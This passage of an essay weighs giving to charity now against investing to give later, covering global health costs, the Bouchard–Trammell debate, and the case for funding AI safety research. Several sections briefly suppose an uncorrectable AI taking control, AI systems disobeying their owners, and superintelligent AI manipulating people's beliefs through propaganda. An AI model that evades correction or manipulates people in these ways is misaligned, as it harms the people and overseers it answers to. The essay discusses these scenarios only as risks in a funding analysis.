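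Coefficient Giving went further in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It raised its planned support for the programmes GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion and halved the good it requires from each dollar of its global health spending. It expects other donors to arrive soon, though it warned that their money might never come, and it wants to save lives while doing so is still cheaper.

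Halving that requirement only returned it to its 2022–23 level. Coefficient Giving had raised the requirement in between because it expected to have less money for the opportunities it had found. So for the last dollar a donor spends, *c* depends on how much everyone else is giving, and it can be negative for several years before it jumps.

### What a donor learns by waiting

While donors use up known opportunities, researchers find new ones. In 2015 GiveWell had three charities that it rated five to ten times as good as giving cash. By 2018 it had seven, rated five to fifteen times as good. In 2025 it estimated that its grants averaged sixteen times its benchmark, which it considers comparable to the old cash-based measure. GiveWell changed its methods over those years and calls its figures "extremely rough", but they don't show the best available aid getting worse.

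One of the newer programmes gives the antibiotic azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso. A large trial found that mass treatment reduced child deaths by about 14%. Another programme adds iron to wheat flour in India for about $0.17 per person. It is much like the salt iodisation opportunities that Hassenfeld thought had run out.

If research doubles the good a dollar can do every ten years, it lowers *c* by about seven percentage points. That would offset most of even the steepest rise in the cost of saving a life with bednets. In his 2018 post, Trammell thought that learning "should swamp all else", because nobody could yet forecast the long-run effects of charity well enough to know whether it did more good than harm. When a reader asked whether donors should fund the research instead of waiting for it, he agreed that this might well be better. If every donor waited for better evidence,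 there would be much less of it, because fewer trials would be run.

For waiting to help, what the donor learns must also change what they do. The new evidence on cash transfers means that people who gave to GiveDirectly years ago did more good than they realised. But that evidence would not have helped a donor who waited and then followed GiveWell's threshold, because the programme is rated at three to four times the benchmark and the threshold is six times.

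### Bouchard and Trammell

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that rising costs would outweigh the returns of a fund that waited a century. In a related discussion, Bouchard calculated that $1 million would save about 285 people today, at $3,500 per life. Invested at 7% a year, it would grow to $868 million by 2126. Bouchard expects that by then the poorest countries will be about as rich as America is now, and that saving a life there will cost about $9 million, as it does in America today. The $868 million would then save only about 96 people.

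The cost has to rise by about 8% a year to go from $3,500 to $9 million in a hundred years, slightly faster than the fund grows. The post uses $5,500 and $7.5 million, which implies 7.5% a year. Either rate is similar to the fastest rise in GiveWell's estimates since 2012, part of which came from correcting errors. The cost would have to keep rising that fast for a century.

Bouchard's 7% return is generous to waiting, however. The following table shows how much harder waiting becomes at lower returns, with no allowance for the risk of losing the fund:

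| Real return | $1 million becomes | Waiting saves more lives if one costs less than | Giving out cash in 2126 does more good if recipients earn less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $868 million | $3.0 million | $43,000 a year |
| 5% | $132 million | $460,000 | $6,600 a year |
| 3.5% | $31 million | $109,000 | $1,600 a year |

The last column compares waiting with Coefficient Giving's current minimum, under which a dollar must do as much good as $1,000 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. At a 7% return, waiting could do more good even if the recipients were as well off as many people in rich countries today. At 3.5%, it could do more good only if the recipients were still extremely poor after another century of growth.

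Trammell replied that giving now could be better than waiting exactly a hundred years, and that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better still. Bouchard's numbers illustrate this. Once the poorest countries have caught up, the cost of saving a life there should rise more slowly, perhaps at 2% a year. A fund still earning 7% would overtake the early gift about 23 years after that. A fund earning 5% would start this period much further behind and need about another hundred years, so it would have to survive for two centuries in all.

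Bouchard also argues that recipients could invest the gift themselves and keep everything it earned, so a foundation that invests for them adds nothing. Trammell answered that in practice recipients would save too little, and that a donor should be more patient than recipients would like.

Bouchard considers it paternalistic to invest money for the poor instead of giving it to them now. The poorest people in the world surely wouldn't want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years, but a donor who waits takes nothing from them, and most of the people she plans to help have not been born. Bouchard suggested helping those people by giving their ancestors enough to invest, such as $100,000 each to 100,000 people instead of $1,000 each to ten million. Families would spend some of the money on their own needs, but that is a loss only if people born later need it more,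 and they usually won't because incomes are rising.

They also disagreed about whether aid can start a poor country growing. Bouchard thought it must be at least a thousand times better to do this now than in a century. Trammell said that it depends on how long the country would otherwise stay poor, and gave an example:

- A stagnant country's people enjoy one unit of wellbeing a year, and without help this will continue for 200 years.
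- Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting growth that immediately raises this to two units a year.
- Investing the money for a century first raises the chance to 4%, after allowing for the risk of losing it.

Giving now produces 1% × 200 = 2 units in expectation, while waiting produces 4% × 100 = 4 units. An early success is worth twice as much as a late one, because it lasts 200 years instead of 100, but it is only a quarter as likely.

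Trammell made up the probabilities, and the result depends on the country staying poor. If it would start growing by itself after 133 years, the two plans do equal good. Suppose instead that the country either stays stagnant for 200 years or catches up by itself after 50, leaving the fund nothing to do there. Waiting then does more good only if the chance of the long stagnation is above 20%. That seems high for most poor countries, and one of Bouchard's readers pointed out that even Burkina Faso, despite its conflicts, has grown quickly for long periods. A chance above 20% may be realistic for the few worst-governed countries, and a fund can choose among them in 2126, when it will know which ones stayed poor.

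Trammell thinks the world should spend somewhat less on poverty now and save somewhat more, but he doesn't think the Against Malaria Foundation should stop buying nets. Bouchard asked how he could know that current spending is too high rather than ten times too low. Trammell can point to other people's impatience, but whether that justifies waiting depends on how fast costs will rise.

### How high are the two rates together?

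The evidence supports a wide range for *c* + *f*:

| Basis for the estimate | *c* + *f*, a year |
|---|---|
| Best aid GiveWell could find, 2015–2025 | about 0%, plus any follow-on growth |
| Cash for the world's poorest tenth, if a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich | 2.6% |
| The same, with GiveWell's steeper curvature of 1.59 | 4.2% |
| Bednets, from the end of 2012 to 2022–24 | about 5%, plus any follow-on growth |
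| Bouchard's forecast for the next century | 7.5% to 8% |

The middle of this range, roughly 3% to 5%, is the most believable for the next few decades. The top depends on a century of very fast catch-up, and the bottom depends on researchers continuing to find new programmes as quickly as donors fully fund the old ones. A fund's expected growth is slightly lower, at 2.5% to 4.5%, so a donor who wants to help poor people should probably lean towards giving now. The margin is small enough that one good discovery or a decade of strong returns could reverse it.

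In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that he would give faster, and that his foundation would spend all its money and close in 2045. He said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people, and that the foundation could reach its goals sooner if it spent more now. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes him telling the *New York Times* that the foundation normally saved a life for $2,000 or $3,000, but was "actually now saving lives for less" because of the problems in the world. The post suggests he may have meant the cuts in American aid.

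A donor who spends a fund evenly over twenty years at a 5% return pays out about 8% of the original sum each year, eight times the starting rate that Trammell's formula gives for a fund with a 1% yearly risk of loss and a curvature of 1. But in his model, patient donors hold back while others spend quickly, then take over when the others' money runs out. Gates has now set a date when some of the money for global health will run out.

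## Why might AI safety research be worth more than any investment return?

When the aim is to help poor people, giving now and investing first do about equally well. Supporters of AI safety research have argued that their cause is different. If advanced AI could kill everyone, or determine how everyone lives from then on, a donor who helps it go well might do more good than they could by investing first, however long the returns compound.

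### The early arguments

In *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Alexander gives three reasons for doubting Hanson's advice: the chance to influence a singularity may pass, a bad singularity would kill everyone before the saver gave, and a good one would leave nobody in need of malaria nets. Only the first is a reason to fund AI safety in particular. The other two are also reasons for a donor who cares only about malaria to give sooner. Alexander's $10,000 calculation, which favoured saving, covered only those two and put no value on influencing AI.

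Two months later, Luke Muehlhauser made a fuller case in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked on the problem since 2000. Muehlhauser included a summary of the argument that the philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the long-run future of humanity matters.
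2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence go better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser compared building a superintelligent machine to launching a probe towards distant solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what the probe carries before it leaves. He thought the machine's values could similarly override every other trend, so schools, vaccines and investment funds would have lasting effects only if they changed how people built it.

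He considered the fourth step "the most dubious part of the argument" and the least studied. Research on strategy, better forecasting or better science in general might improve the outcome more. He also allowed that ordinary aid could do more good through its side effects. Ending iodine deficiency in India, for example, might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, though he thought this unlikely.

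### How large are the stakes?

The first step relies on estimates of how many people could live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If humanity spread through it and each star supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once.

The number is much higher if future people can be minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumed that one star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs 10^17. Multiplying the first figure by the number of stars and dividing by the second gives 10^38 minds. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing about 10^29 possible lives, or more than 10^13 if only biological people count.

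Bostrom concluded from these figures that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including faster technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, but nobody could realistically change the date of space settlement by more than a few decades. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

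The conclusion is much weaker for people who think that only those who exist now, or will exist anyway, can be harmed. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years each on Bostrom's estimate. He called reducing the risk "very important but not completely dominating" in that case, and compared extinction to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. People who hold this view may even want advanced AI sooner, because if it could greatly extend human life, many people alive now would die of old age during a long delay for safety.

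### What might $1 billion buy?

Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of AI safety research lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. The following table compares this with aid. It assumes that saving a life through aid costs $5,000 today, slightly more than GiveWell expected its 2025 grants to cost per life saved.

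| Use of $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| Aid now | 200,000 |
| AI safety research now | 820,000 |
| Aid after 50 years at 5%, if costs stay the same | 2.3 million |
| Aid after 50 years at 5%, if costs rise 3% a year | 520,000 |
| Aid after 50 years at 5%, if costs rise 5% a year | 200,000 |

AI safety research does about four times as much good as giving aid now. But investing for fifty years at 5% multiplies the money by 11.5, so giving aid later does more good than research unless the cost of saving a life rises by more than 2.1% a year. A 1% yearly risk of losing the fund lowers that threshold to 1.1%. If costs rise by 3% to 5% a year, research does more good, though not by much at 3%.

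The result depends on a made-up probability. If $1 billion lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 50,000, research would save 164,000 people alive today at $6,100 each, and a donor who counted only those people should give to aid. The gap also narrows if we count years of life instead of lives. If a bednet gives a small child 60 more years and avoiding extinction gives the average person 40, research's original advantage over aid falls from about four times to less than three.

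### Counting people who aren't born yet

A much smaller effect is enough if future people count equally. Bostrom later estimated the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives, even if humanity never leaves Earth and nobody creates digital minds. About that many people would live if the population stayed at one billion for a billion years. With this figure, research in the example saves a life for a tenth of a cent. It would save more lives per dollar than aid now even if the $1 billion lowered the risk by only one in 50 billion.

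Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are too high. One reason is that humanity would have to survive every later danger to last a billion years. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, or only ten centuries if the risk is 10%.

Suppose every century carries the same risk of human extinction, *r*, and somebody removes all of this century's risk. If *r* is higher, removing it is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is also shorter, at 1/*r* centuries on average. The expected gain is therefore *r* × 1/*r*, or one century of human life, whether *r* is 1% or 50%.

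The next table applies this to the $1 billion example, assuming that 10 billion people are born each century if the risk stays constant:

| Assumption | Lives at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8.2 billion | $1,200 |
| Risk stays at 10% a century | 100 billion | $100 |
| Risk stays at 1% a century | 1 trillion | $10 |
| Humanity lasts a billion years | 10^16 | $0.001 |

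To expect humanity to last a billion years, a donor has to believe the risk will fall to about one in 10 million per century. If she also thinks AI is dangerous now, she has to believe she lives in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will end. Supporters of AI safety can expect it to end because AI with good goals might protect humanity against later dangers, including new weapons and other AI systems. An invention that made only this century safer would do far less good.

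She doesn't have to be confident that this will happen. If there is a 1% chance that the danger passes and humanity then lasts a billion years, the expected number of lives at stake is still 10^14, and research saves a life for ten cents. Thorstad's objection therefore fully applies only to someone who is nearly certain that the risk will stay high. For anyone else, almost all the value of the research comes from an optimistic possibility that may be unlikely.

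### Does the best cause have to come first?

Even if AI safety is the best cause, it doesn't follow that a donor should fund it now. She could invest $1 billion and fund AI safety research later. Whether that does more good depends on how likely it is that research will still be able to help:

| Years invested at 5% | Money available | Waiting wins if the chance that research can still help exceeds |
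|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6 billion | 61% |
| 20 | $2.7 billion | 38% |
| 50 | $11.5 billion | 9% |

These thresholds assume that each dollar of research works as well later as it does today, and that nothing happens to the fund. Diminishing returns would raise them. If the effect of research grows only with the square root of what a donor spends, $11.5 billion does 3.4 times as much as $1 billion, and the 50-year threshold becomes about 30%. Better knowledge of what to fund would lower the thresholds.

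The number of future lives doesn't appear in the table. Raising the stakes from 8 billion lives to 10^16 increases the value of research now and research later by the same factor. Astronomical stakes can therefore be a reason to fund AI safety over bednets, but they don't determine when to give. By Bostrom's reckoning, a fifty-year delay in settling the galaxies matters only as much as a 1 in 20 million change in the risk of catastrophe, so a utilitarian should wait if waiting would lower the risk by more than that.

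The case for funding AI safety now rather than later also assumes that the opportunity could end. If investments return 5% a year and research stays equally effective, giving now does more good only if the chance of the opportunity ending is above about 4.8% a year. It could end because an AI that nobody can correct takes control, another disaster comes first, or researchers solve the problem and need no more money.

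Some work may also be impossible to hurry. Muehlhauser worried that powerful people wouldn't take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, and that researchers would then struggle to develop the necessary mathematics in time. A large fund could hire more mathematicians at that point, but it couldn't give them more time.

### A googol dollars or 10^52 lives?

*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* compares the size of the future with the power of compounding. Its writer already spent much of his time on existential risk because a catastrophe could mean the loss of 10^52 lives, or 10^31 if only biological beings count. But Hanson's googol-fold (10^100) return over 12,000 years looked even larger, so investing seemed to deserve some of the writer's money too.

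One number counts lives and the other is a multiple of a sum of money, so the two are not comparable. The money also could not grow that far, because there would be no atoms left to buy long before then. Shulman points out that a donor can instead make a safe future more likely. This also counts against investing, since a catastrophe that kills everyone would end the fund too.

A more realistic comparison uses shares of the world economy. A $1 billion fund that earns 5% while the economy grows at 2.25% would take about 430 years to equal a year's world output. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 preserves, in expectation, a ten-thousandth of every year's output for as long as humanity would otherwise last. That adds up to 1.2 years of output over Hanson's 12,000 years, slightly more than the fund, and 100,000 years of output over a billion years. The fund could grow somewhat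 larger than a year's output, but it could never exceed the world's total wealth.

This comparison favours safety research only if humanity stays safe afterwards. If the risk stays at 10% a century, a 1 in 10,000 reduction preserves about a tenth of a year's output, and a fund that survives does more good. But a fund has little chance of surviving 430 years at that level of risk.

Hanson raised the case for saving again in a comment on Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell post, *The moral value of the far future*. Karnofsky had objected that plans to help distant generations were too speculative, and Hanson replied that simply saving resources for them was very robust. Karnofsky disagreed, because he would find it hard to write instructions for spending money in a hundred years that he could trust to reflect his values. He also pointed out that $1,000 growing to $1 million over 350 years doesn't mean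 the investment has created $1 million of value, since much of the interest may just compensate people for waiting. Trammell's patient donor treats that compensation as a gain, because she is willing to wait without it.

### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a large enough reward can justify giving up any certain good for any chance of that reward, however small. Suppose somebody asks for $1 billion and offers a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving 10^52 lives. The expected number of lives saved is 10^22, so anyone who simply maximises expected value should pay rather than spend the money on aid that would save 200,000 people, a conclusion few people would accept.

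Rejecting the offer is easier than saying which step in the reasoning is wrong. Karnofsky saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's argument, but gave it only limited weight because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about a distant future. He thought people had a much better record of shaping the future by taking clear opportunities to do good, and cited the steam engine, whose long-run benefits were far larger than its makers had in mind. People who do concrete work can also learn from the results, while someone who acts on a theory about the far future may never find out that it was wrong.

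Karnofsky considered work on catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy, partly because philanthropists gave many of these risks little attention. He also thought that people who understood a risky project well could be right to back it. But he rejected the idea that the size of the future makes work on catastrophic risks clearly the best option.

Supporters of AI safety reply that the probabilities are not tiny. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which is far higher than 1 in 10^30. At the rate in the example, a $10,000 gift has only a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, but many other people are giving too, and each voter in a large election has a similarly small chance of deciding the result.

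This answers the charge of fanaticism well for a donor whose case holds up when she counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. She is making an ordinary bet on reducing a public danger, and any benefit to people in the far future is a bonus. A donor who thinks her money has far less effect, and relies on 10^16 or 10^52 future lives to make up the difference, is still open to the charge.

### What does a dollar of research achieve?

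A high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that money can lower it. An early post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, tried to estimate the effect of persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. It assumed a 10% risk from AI, and supposed that a hundred good papers at $100,000 each would convince the 30% of researchers who were unconcerned but open to persuasion. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

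(0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10^−9

The post multiplied this by 7 billion people and got a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct figure is 21. Its author was "instantly suspicious" even of the lower figure. The model implies that $10 million would reduce extinction risk by three percentage points. It also assumes that a researcher who reads and accepts the case for safety will build safe systems, which is possible only if someone has worked out how.

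Economists have approached the question from the other side, by asking how much the removal of the risk would be worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's yearly share of national output. To find how much society should spend, he multiplies three numbers:

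- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which he puts at 0.01 or more
- the size of the risk, which he puts at 1%
- the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year

The product is 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of national output on lowering the risk. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% a year in most of the cases he tried, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and research does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, even with AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, but this assumes the risk would be eliminated entirely, which no one can currently offer.

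Neither result shows that a donor should prefer AI safety to aid. Jones had no measurements of how well research works, so he tried a wide range of assumptions. His middle assumptions are that half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and that spending a year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. If world output is about $100 trillion, that spending would save 20.5 million people alive today in expectation, at $4.9 million each. American regulators would consider that good value, but bednets save a life for about a thousandth of the price.

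The $1 billion example therefore assumes that research is about 4,000 times as effective per dollar as Jones's middle case does. This is possible, since the first grants in a small field can pay for its best ideas, while a programme costing a whole year's world output would have to fund many poor ones. But nobody has measured how much better the first grants are. Estimates of the cost of saving a present life range from five cents, using the early post's corrected figures, to about $5 million, which is 100 million times as much.

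More recent work describes the possible effects in more detail but still has to assume how well safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a leading AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in those months.

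If research worked that well, its value would far exceed anything in the $1 billion example. But Gan presents the numbers as scenarios built on judgements about risk, not as estimates. A donor also cannot redirect a company's computers. She can pay for outside research or for campaigns to persuade companies and governments, but the model does not price either.

### Could safety research make things worse?

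Safety research can also do the opposite of what its funders intended. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which may earn its makers more money and speed up the next system. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance AI's capabilities, and that regulators would find it hard to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. In his model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share of computing power for safety before knowing how well the research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

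*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, safety measures may only delay the failure until the systems are more powerful and can do more harm. Efforts to limit the damage afterwards depend on fallible people and institutions, and the damage will sometimes outpace the defences by chance alone. The paper does not object to ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, unless they encourage faster development of more powerful AI.

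The argument depends heavily on failure being inevitable. Gaining time is valuable if research can permanently prevent the worst failures, or if a small early accident leads people to build later systems more carefully. But the argument can matter to a donor even if it isn't right in general. Suppose there is a 60% chance that her $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected number of present lives saved falls from 820,000 to 164,000, fewer than aid would save.

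Counting future generations doesn't remove this problem. With 10^16 lives at stake, the same gift still looks far better than aid, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it looks like one of the most harmful ways to spend $1 billion. The larger the stakes, the more a donor needs to know whether a project helps or harms. She can avoid some of the danger by choosing projects that do little to make AI more capable, such as tests for dangerous behaviour.

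### Hanson's doubts

Hanson thinks donors are wrong about the danger as well as the timing. In his 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he expected AI to develop much as other broad technologies have, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and problems that people mostly solve as they appear. He argued that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company or an army might disobey its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes do that too, and societies have ways of dealing with it. He suggested liability insurance for harm to bystanders, such as accidents with AI-driven cars.

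Insurance is a poor answer to an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Hanson's argument therefore relies on competition and gradual progress to prevent one. He thought a single system could overwhelm the rest of the world only if a few discoveries produced a far larger jump in ability than the history of innovation suggests. He didn't mind small groups studying that scenario, with budgets in proportion to its small probability. He was puzzled that many experts rejected the scenario but still wanted a large effort immediately.

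In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had already said that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and early spending has an opportunity cost. The 2022 post added that investing the money now "gives us far more money to spend on analysis later". Hanson was applying his general case for waiting to AI safety, which its supporters considered an exception. A donor could accept his argument even if she considered AI the greatest danger humanity faces.

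*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* answers him without assuming a sudden jump. It agrees that waiting would be very tempting if people will know much more later and can turn today's resources into far larger ones. But superintelligent AI may arrive soon after human-level AI makes it obvious that giving machines the right goals is difficult. Donors who waited would then have the knowledge and money to help, but little time to use them.

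Superintelligent systems might also change what people believe and want, through propaganda, cults or persuasive philosophical arguments. People without an equally capable AI on their side might be unable to protect their minds, even if the law still protected their property. A patient fund could then face a new kind of value drift, in which its trustees keep full legal control of the money but sincerely decide to spend it on something the donor would have hated.

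Hanson's strongest point is that engineers usually need to see how a technology works in practice before they can control it. In 2022 he said that AI made up less than 5% of the economy and that people had only vague ideas of what systems with a much larger role would look like. The same point favours spending on safety research once those details become visible. By November 2026, Gan was comparing proposals to move frontier companies' computing power into safety research and working out how early in an 18-month takeoff the companies should use it.

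## How likely is it that the best time to spend is now?

People who want to fund AI safety research now usually believe that the next few decades matter far more than most of the future. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) gives a general reason to doubt this. Civilisation may last for billions of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best time to act fell within the lifetimes of today's donors.

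The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill knew of two views that might support this. One is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". The other, "value lock-in", is that somebody will soon invent a technology, most likely superintelligent AI, that lets its controllers set civilisation's values permanently.

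### What makes a time influential

MacAskill calls a time influential if a given amount of money or work can do a lot of expected good when spent directly rather than invested. This depends on what people know as well as what opportunities they have. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

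MacAskill addresses longtermist donors, who mainly want the very long-run future to go well. If that future lasts a billion years, a donor who waits two centuries misses almost none of it, and at a 5% annual return her money grows 17,000-fold in that time. He concludes that she should save unless the present is exceptionally influential.

### A one in a million chance

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) gives an earlier version of the argument. It supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes the expected future at least a million centuries long. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. If the most influential century has to fall in the first tenth of the future, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

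A probability like this, set before looking at the evidence, is called a prior. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence for a claim by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill noted that a well-run trial with a just-significant result has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10,000. He doubted that informal arguments about AI and other dangers could be nearly that strong.

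People also tend to overrate their own time. More than 2,000 years ago Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill reasoned that if even one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like the hinge to people living in it, then the fact that ours looks like the hinge has a Bayes factor of at most about 100. That would raise a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

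His own estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up". He had moved far from his prior because civilisation is young, occupies a single planet and is growing too fast to continue that way for long. In the 2020 version he wrote that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least 10% to the 10,000 years around now. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10% gives this century 0.1%. One informal premise therefore multiplies the 1 in a million by a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with his doubts about what informal arguments can do.

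### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so the chance that it happens in a given century should fall as the centuries go on.

He illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If every possible rate is equally likely at the outset, then after *n* periods without the event, its chance in the next period is

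1 / (*n* + 2)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of 1 in 2,002. Ord slightly preferred a related rule, the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002. He then measured history in lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. That raises the two probabilities to about 5% and 2.5%.

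| Prior | Chance for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Chance after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 | 0.01% |
| Uniform over the first 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 445 | 2.4% |
| Laplace, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 | 4.8% |
| Jeffreys, counting lives | 2.5% | 4.3 | 72% |
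| Laplace, counting lives | 5% | 2.1 | 84% |

Evidence as strong as that from one ordinary trial raises the probability above 10% under the last prior, but even decisive evidence leaves it at 1 in 10,000 under the first.

MacAskill replied that, by Laplace's rule, the first human should have expected a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution. Ord said he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because a strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also thought the uniform prior was too strong, since it made extinction or lock-in this century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the actual dangers. MacAskill agreed that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but thought Ord's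 rule overstated how much more likely.

Ord added that a donor who cannot choose between the priors should mix them, and that any serious weight on his would leave a substantial probability. With 10% on his prior and 90% on the uniform one, the probability for this century is about 0.5%. But that assumes she sets the weights after taking account of history. Under Laplace's rule, humanity had only a 1 in 21 chance of getting through twenty such periods without extinction or lock-in, and it did get through them. If she had set the weights beforehand, that history should have lowered her weight on Ord's prior from 10% to about 0.5%, making the probability for this century roughly 1 in 4,000. That is far below Ord's 5%, but still about 250 times the uniform figure.

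### Is it stranger to be influential or to be early?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020) that MacAskill had misidentified the coincidence. If the future is vast, it is already astonishing to be among the first 100 billion people. If about a tenth of those people are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times more surprising than that. Shlegeris thought that anyone who finds this too unlikely should conclude that the future is short, or that they live in a simulation, before concluding that early people have little influence.

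He added that the same suspicion applies to patient philanthropy. If money compounds for centuries, a person who can invest near the beginning of history has a far better opportunity than almost anyone born later. MacAskill does not contradict himself, because his definition leaves out investment. But a donor who distrusts every claim to be special has no more reason to save than to spend.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) identifies a fault in how the 2019 post handled uncertainty about the number of centuries left. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more follow. The chance that this century is the most influential of those that remain is then just over 10%, because it is certain to be the most influential if it is the last. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, wrongly gives a chance of 1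 in 900,000. The prior should be the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries left, including this one, not 1 divided by the average of *N*.

MacAskill avoids this by asking only about cases in which humanity has a vast future. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject, because a donor who knew humanity would survive would see no urgency in preventing its extinction. Parfit meant a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen is right about that, but his correction doesn't show that spending now would help, because this century could be humanity's last without anybody being able to prevent it.

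### Does influence keep rising with knowledge?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't need a prior, is that if knowledge keeps growing, people in the next century should be better at spending today's money than its owners are. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw. She knew of no existential risk she could reduce, and her moral views would appal most people today. She would have done more good by passing her money on to present-day donors. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of someone in 1970, before scientists had described nuclear winter and before population ethics was a serious field. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, so donors would not wait for ever.

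The argument from moral progress depends on what the donor wants. A Victorian who only wanted Victorian values to prevail would have been foolish to leave money to people who rejected those values. MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that some values are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, which makes him more willing to trust later generations.

Mogensen points out that the rising trend would make the present the most influential time so far, which is the kind of claim that MacAskill's first argument gives reason to distrust. He also thinks MacAskill measured the wrong thing, because a donor has to compare spending with investing. If both have become more effective at the same pace, the trend gives her no reason to prefer either. The line between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a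 religion's values in 1600 as spending. A grant that trains new AI safety researchers could count as either.

Shlegeris accepted that influence is probably still rising and expected the year in which somebody builds the first superintelligence to matter more than 2020 did. But if influence comes from the risk of extinction, it cannot rise for long, because humanity would not survive many centuries of growing danger.

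### What a donor actually has to believe

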